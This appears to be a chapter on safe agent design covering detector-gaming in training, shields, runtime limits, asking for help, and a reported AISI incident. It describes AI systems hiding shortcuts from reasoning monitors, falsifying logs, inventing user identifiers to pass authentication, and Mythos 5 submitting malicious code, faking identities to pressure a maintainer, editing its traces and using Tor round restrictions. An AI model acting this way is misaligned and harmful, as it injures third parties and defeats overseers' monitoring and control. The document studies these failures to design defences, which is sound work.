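A policy can fool the detector that measures its violations, as the simulated claw fooled the judges who watched it through a camera. Training against a detector can therefore lower the measured violations by reducing actual violations or by replacing them with ones the detector misses.

Suppose a robot has 100 collisions in 1,000 trips and a sensor registers 80 of them. Training penalises each registered collision. Afterwards the robot has 90 collisions in 1,000 trips, and the sensor registers 27. Registered collisions have fallen by about two thirds, but actual collisions have fallen by only a tenth. If the designers put the sensor's count into the robust constraint, they can prove that the count stays within budget under every kernel in 𝒫 and still have almost as many collisions as before. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalties can teach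 a policy which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed, making it hard for supervisors to tell whether it has improved.

Google reported a case like this in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

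Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

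This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Training reduced these mentions because they drew the penalty, and the figures do not show that the model intended to hide anything.

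Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that the strength of training matters. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, found that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved as long as the optimization was light. The same research also showed how much of the ability to detect cheating a developer can lose, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers penalised the reasoning of another agent, it cheated less often but stopped mentioning the cheating that continued.

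A good result after training can therefore be ambiguous. One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests gives a model a reason to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, the rate of misaligned actions on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the rate of reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the intended reasons or still reasoned about oversight without writing it down.

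Developers can keep some detectors out of training as a precaution. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage from its safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. This means the company cannot use its most informative detector to correct the model directly. Indirect pressure can also remain because, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out, developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and then improve the model's scores on them. This removes the failures that somebody noticed, and may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is monitoring them.

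## What can operational constraints still do when the goal is wrong?

Operational constraints can prevent listed harms whatever goal an agent pursues, even if nobody knows what that goal is. A locked stairwell door keeps the parcel robot off the stairs even if the robot behaves well only while the inspectors' beacon is on. But the lock cannot make the robot deliver its parcel or prevent harm on the robot's side of the door.

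A robust constrained MDP, as Ma and colleagues define it, selects one policy and requires a guarantee for that policy alone:

for the chosen π and every P ∈ 𝒫, π stays within budget under P

A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that blocks or replaces dangerous actions. If F(π) is the behaviour that results when the agent follows π and the shield filters its actions, designers can aim for a guarantee that covers every policy as well as every kernel:

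for every π and every P ∈ 𝒫, F(π) stays safe under P

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's choice, and returns the choice that the system will carry out. The function does not depend on the agent's policy π, so the designers can build it without knowing which policy they will get. π can be a policy that pursues a proxy, one that behaves well only in tests, or a later retrained version.

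### Building a shield for the corridor

Suppose the coin in the five-cell corridor is now in cell 0 and cell 4 is an open stairwell. The agent still starts in cell 2, but it can now wait as well as try to move left or right.

The designers first list the unsafe states, here only cell 4. They then find the other cells from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Let W₀ be all the cells not on the list, and let W₁ be the cells in W₀ that have an action certain to keep the agent in W₀ under every kernel in 𝒫. The designers calculate W₂ from W₁ in the same way, and continue until no more cells drop out. In this corridor, none drop out because the agent can always wait, so the final set W contains cells 0 to 3.

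The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the agent in W under every kernel in 𝒫. In cell 3, moving right could take the agent to cell 4, so the shield allows only waiting and moving left. The shield also needs a fallback action for when the agent chooses a forbidden one. In this example, the fallback can be waiting.

An agent that starts in W can therefore never leave it. Every action that reaches the environment leads to another state in W, where at least one allowed action is again available. This holds for every policy because the argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

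A larger uncertainty set can change where the shield stops the agent. Suppose the floor of cell 3 slopes, and 𝒫 includes a kernel under which an agent there may slide into the stairwell whatever action it takes. Cell 3 is then no longer in W, and the shield has to stop the agent in cell 2.

With the original floor, an agent with the goal "go right" walks to cell 3 and stays there, because the shield makes it wait whenever it tries to move farther right. It never falls down the stairs, but it never gets the coin either. An agent with the goal "go to the coin" moves left from the start, and the shield does not affect it.

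The shield also does not prevent harms that are not on the list, and it can make them worse. If a fragile cable crosses cell 3, for example, an agent following "go right" will stand on it until the episode ends. Without the shield, the agent would step on the cable only briefly before falling.

### When some risk is unavoidable

This kind of shield requires certainty, which some uncertainty sets rule out. An L1 set of radius 0.1 around every transition lets Nature move the agent to cell 4 with probability 0.05 from anywhere, even while it waits. W would then contain no cell from which the agent still has to act. A KL set avoids this problem because it gives no probability to transitions that the nominal kernel excludes, but the shield then relies on those transitions being truly impossible. Heck and colleagues similarly object that classical shields may block most actions because each has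 a tiny chance of eventually leading to harm.

Designers can instead accept a small probability of harm, but checking each action separately does not limit the total risk. If a shield allows any action that adds at most 0.02 to the risk, an agent that takes ten actions at that limit has about an 18% chance of causing harm.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield for probabilistic safety cannot both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. In a version of their example, a robot enters the left or the right room with equal probability. Each room has a shortcut that always causes a collision and a detour that never does, and the designers accept a collision probability of 0.5. The two policies that take the shortcut in only one room are therefore safe. But a shield that leaves both unchanged must allow the shortcut in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always collides.

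*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) avoids this conflict by making the agent divide its permitted risk between the rooms before it enters one. If the agent assigns a risk of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5, the shield allows the shortcut only on the left. A policy that prefers the shortcut on the right can reverse the assignment. Every safe policy can therefore run, provided it commits to a suitable division.

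The shield starts with a limit p on the probability of breaking a safety rule. For each state, it uses an upper bound on the lowest violation probability the agent can achieve from that state under the worst kernel. At every step, the agent chooses an action and a risk budget for each possible next state, and no budget may be below that state's bound. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget, under the worst kernel, is at most the current one. A state where the agent has broken the rule needs a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation can never exceed p.

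Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the uncertainty set from recorded transitions, so the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence that the set contains the true kernel. In their experiments, these shields kept agents safe in environments with unknown dynamics, and returns rose with the number of samples. Shields built from a single estimate of each transition probability could violate the safety requirement. They also note that methods for robust constrained MDPs that penalize unsafe behavior often work well in practice, but cannot guarantee safety at every moment of training and use.

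In experiments by Heck and colleagues, a shield's strictness depended on what it was built to assume about the policy's actions on other paths. A shield built on the worst-case assumption allowed the same actions as a classical shield. One built on the best-case assumption blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee was weaker. Shields extended step by step were safe and allowed much more than the worst-case ones, although building them could require a very large number of recorded histories and actions.

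Some shields check safety only a fixed number of steps ahead. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with at least a set probability. Unlucky transitions may still lead the agent to a state where no action meets this requirement. The shield then needs another rule, such as allowing only the safest available action.

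A misaligned agent may use the whole risk allowance. If the permitted collision risk is 1% per trip, a robot with the intended goal may cause far fewer collisions than the limit allows, because it has no reason to cause any. A robot whose proxy goal benefits from collisions could cause a collision on about one trip in every hundred without exceeding the limit.

### Runtime limits on language-model agents

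Language-model agents act mainly through tool calls, which are structured commands such as a request to refund an order or run a program. Other software can check each call before carrying it out. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language in which users write rules for these checks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds rules about sequences of calls, such as requiring an agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Its system can check a call while the model is still writing it.

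*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to intervene earlier by estimating the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state. The calculation adds only milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to choose an action. But the estimate comes from a Markov chain, which doesn't model the agent's choice of actions and so is tied to a particular way of acting. Its predictions may fail if the agent pursues a different goal in a new situation. A shield built from an MDP doesn't have this limitation because it covers every action the agent could take.

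Blocking a bad action does not ensure that the agent finds a good one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, discusses tests on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to make transactions for simulated users. Some models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and after the system blocked one violation, they found other unsafe ways to continue. The survey concludes that no current system reliably turns safe individual actions into safely completed tasks at scale.

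A rule can fail even if the software enforces it every time. For example, if the rule requires only that a refund request contain a customer number, a made-up number will satisfy it. The designers need a rule that compares the number with the logged-in user's account, using information the model cannot change.

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) separates safe successes, unsafe successes and failures, because a single success rate can hide the effect of runtime checks. Suppose an agent without checks completes 40 of 100 tasks safely and 30 unsafely, and fails at the other 30. If checks stop all 30 unsafe successes and the agent finds a safe alternative in five of those tasks, its overall success rate falls from 70% to 45%, although the number of tasks it completes safely rises from 40 to 45.

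Checks can also raise the overall success rate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small programs that compare a proposed tool call with the contents of a database. An agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to undo the mistake. If a check blocks the cancellation, an agent pursuing the intended task can still complete it. If the agent's goal is to cancel the wrong booking, the same check prevents the damage but gives the agent no reason to choose the right one.

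### Conditions for a guarantee that covers every policy

Every action that can cause the listed harm must pass through the shield. If the parcel robot can control its wheels through a maintenance port that bypasses the shield, the proof does not cover actions that use that port. The agent must also be unable to edit the shield, its rules or the records it relies on. These requirements become harder to ensure as agents improve, because agents may find actions that the designers left out of their model.

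The shield must also recognise unsafe states correctly. If a camera cannot detect glass doors, a shield that relies on it may classify a route through one as safe. A measured cost that misses some collisions causes the same problem as in training, except that the agent does not need to learn how to exploit it, because the shield will allow those collisions.

The model must be accurate even in states that the robot has rarely visited. Suppose a robot has gone through a narrow doorway ten times without a collision, although the true risk is 20%. A shield based on the observed frequency will treat the doorway as safe. If the robot uses the doorway once in 1,000 trips, it will collide there on average once in 5,000 trips, so the error may go unnoticed. But a robot with a proxy goal on the other side may use the doorway on every trip, which raises the average to one collision in five trips.

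A wrong goal can therefore turn a small average error in the model into a large one. This can happen without the agent looking for errors, because its goal may be in a part of the building with little data. A set with a valid confidence bound helps, because the set is large when there are few records, and the shield will then usually close the doorway until there is more data. The set does not give this protection if the designers chose it by hand or if the floor has changed since they collected the data.

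The fallback must be safe too. Waiting is safe in the corridor, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit can block an evacuation, and a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. The construction therefore requires an action that keeps the system safe in the future as well as at the next step.

### Permissions and spending limits

Designers can often limit an agent without modelling its environment in detail, for example by withholding permissions. A robot without a key to the stairwell cannot open the door, and a programming agent that can only read a database cannot delete it. Designers can set these limits without estimating how likely the agent is to misuse the access.

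Operational constraints can also cap what an agent uses up. If the system refuses any payment larger than the balance in the agent's account, the agent cannot spend more than its starting amount in any run. The budget in a constrained MDP is weaker because it limits only expected spending, so a few runs can go far over it. To enforce a hard cap, the system must know the most an action could use before carrying it out.

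*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of harm that a limit on an agent's actions could reduce. In one, an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended requests to another service. In the other, which they classify as goal misgeneralization, an agent sends spam to maximise the number of replies to its emails. A limit of 200 requests or 20 emails would stop most of these actions, although each of the 20 emails could still be harmful.

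Caps also have to apply to the right unit. A limit of 20 emails per account does little if the agent can open new accounts, and the same limit per run allows 2,000 emails over 100 runs. Designers who want to limit the total have to count the actions of all agents across all accounts and runs.

Syed and colleagues recommend matching safeguards to the likely consequences of failure, with the strictest for irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure. They also warn of approval fatigue. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests, so requiring approval for every action may provide less oversight than requiring it only for the few with serious consequences.

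### Asking for help

An agent could also decide for itself when it needs supervision. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has trained only on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in its way. Its training is consistent with breaking a vase being bad, good or unimportant, so it can't work out which from that training, however much it thinks. It could instead recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask someone.

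Plaut describes how Trinh and colleagues and Czempin and colleagues tested this idea in CoinRun. In the later version, an agent that asks for help hands control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The researchers compared the reward that different methods earned at the same rate of asking. Their baseline asked at random at the start of a level. This baseline is demanding because handing more levels to the mentor raises the average reward even when the levels are chosen at random. For example, if the agent earns 8 points alone and the mentor earns 10, asking at random in half the levels earns an average of 9. Using a detector to decide when to ask is useful only if the average is higher than 9 at the same rate of asking.

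Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did not beat this baseline. They included an ensemble method and two versions of SVDD, a technique that learns a boundary around familiar data. The only new thing in the picture is the position of a small coin, and Plaut suspects the detectors failed because this change is much subtler than those researchers usually test.

Two simple methods did best, but with only moderate success. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that runs past the coin tends to stay in the level longer. If that probability is 2%, an agent that gets the coin in 20 steps will ask in about 33% of levels, while one still running after 200 steps will have asked in about 98%.

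Plaut points out that this second method relies on the wrong goal being harmless. Running to the end wall wastes time but does no damage, so the mentor can still get the coin. If the agent did something irreversible at step 30, it would have asked for help by then in only about 45% of levels.

Asking for help also relies on the agent's cooperation. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking and misreport its uncertainty, and proposes the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents later. Shields and withheld permissions do not need the agent's cooperation. Designers can combine the two approaches by letting the agent ask about unclear cases while separate software requires approval for a fixed list of dangerous actions.

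### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how different limits performed against a capable agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

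In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When people questioned the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the safeguards Anthropic uses for generally released models were off, and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

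It is unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, but by means its operators did not want, and AISI had not told it to avoid social engineering. Some task descriptions also wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Whatever the cause, the operators needed limits that did not depend on the agent's judgement.

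A strict limit on network access would probably have mattered most. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, while the agents' stated need was to download tools. If the network had allowed only downloads from approved sites, the agent could not have submitted code, opened accounts or sent messages to strangers. Blocking a few known sites would have been weaker, because the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project.

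The isolation AISI had in place held, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's other systems. But the isolation did not protect the people the agents could reach over the internet.

Stronger instructions would have helped less than operational constraints. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary the model used to continue its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, although when asked directly it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

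That section had a large effect, and the researchers note that operators would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for an action that could harm strangers. Unlike an instruction, a network filter outside the agent's control works even when the policy doesn't comply.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Using one of those models would therefore have reduced the risk considerably, but AISI's job was to test what Mythos 5 could do.

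The cyber classifiers might also have stopped the attack, but only if they recognised an action as harmful. This may be hard when each step resembles ordinary work, such as opening an account or proposing a code change.

Earlier detection could have limited the damage. The unsanctioned behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed it only when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, and then stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged the problem when the agent created its first fake account.

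A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it examines. In the replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so a monitor that relied on such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. When Mythos 5 did discuss its target, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because it noticed a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants.

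Anthropic believes its own systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it. The traffic through Tor, by contrast, was suspicious regardless of what the model wrote about it.

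AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and changed how it designs them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). AISI later concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

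### Lost performance and false assurance

Limits can also prevent useful work. If the coin is in cell 4 and the designers have listed that cell as unsafe, the shield blocks an agent whose goal is "go to the coin" as well as one whose goal is "go right". AISI has a similar problem, because an agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker would, and the test would underestimate the danger. AISI wants controls that keep the tests realistic, so it has to decide case by case what access an agent needs.

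The loss is easiest to accept when the action is rare and its harm is irreversible. Requiring approval to delete a customer database takes a few minutes a month. Requiring it for every database query could make the agent useless, and approvers would soon stop reading the queries. More data can also reduce the loss, as in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, but only if someone can collect it safely.

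False assurance is harder to notice. A shielded "go right" agent never falls down the stairs, so its safety record matches that of an agent with the right goal. An operator who looks only at accidents may decide the shield is no longer needed. Recording how often the shield intervenes is more informative, because "go right" triggers it in every episode that reaches cell 3 and "go to the coin" never does.

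Training behind a shield can produce the same mistake. Suppose one policy always waits in cell 3, while another always tries to move right and the shield makes it wait. Both produce the same states and executed actions, so they earn the same reward, and training does not favour the one that would be safe without the shield. The designers could penalise interventions to separate the two policies, but the agent might then learn to favour harmful actions that the shield does not recognise.

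Limits are still needed when a model has been tested before release. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its own cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a challenge that cannot be solved by permitted means. These tests can reveal similar failures, but an agent that passes them still needs a network filter if it could harm people in some other way.
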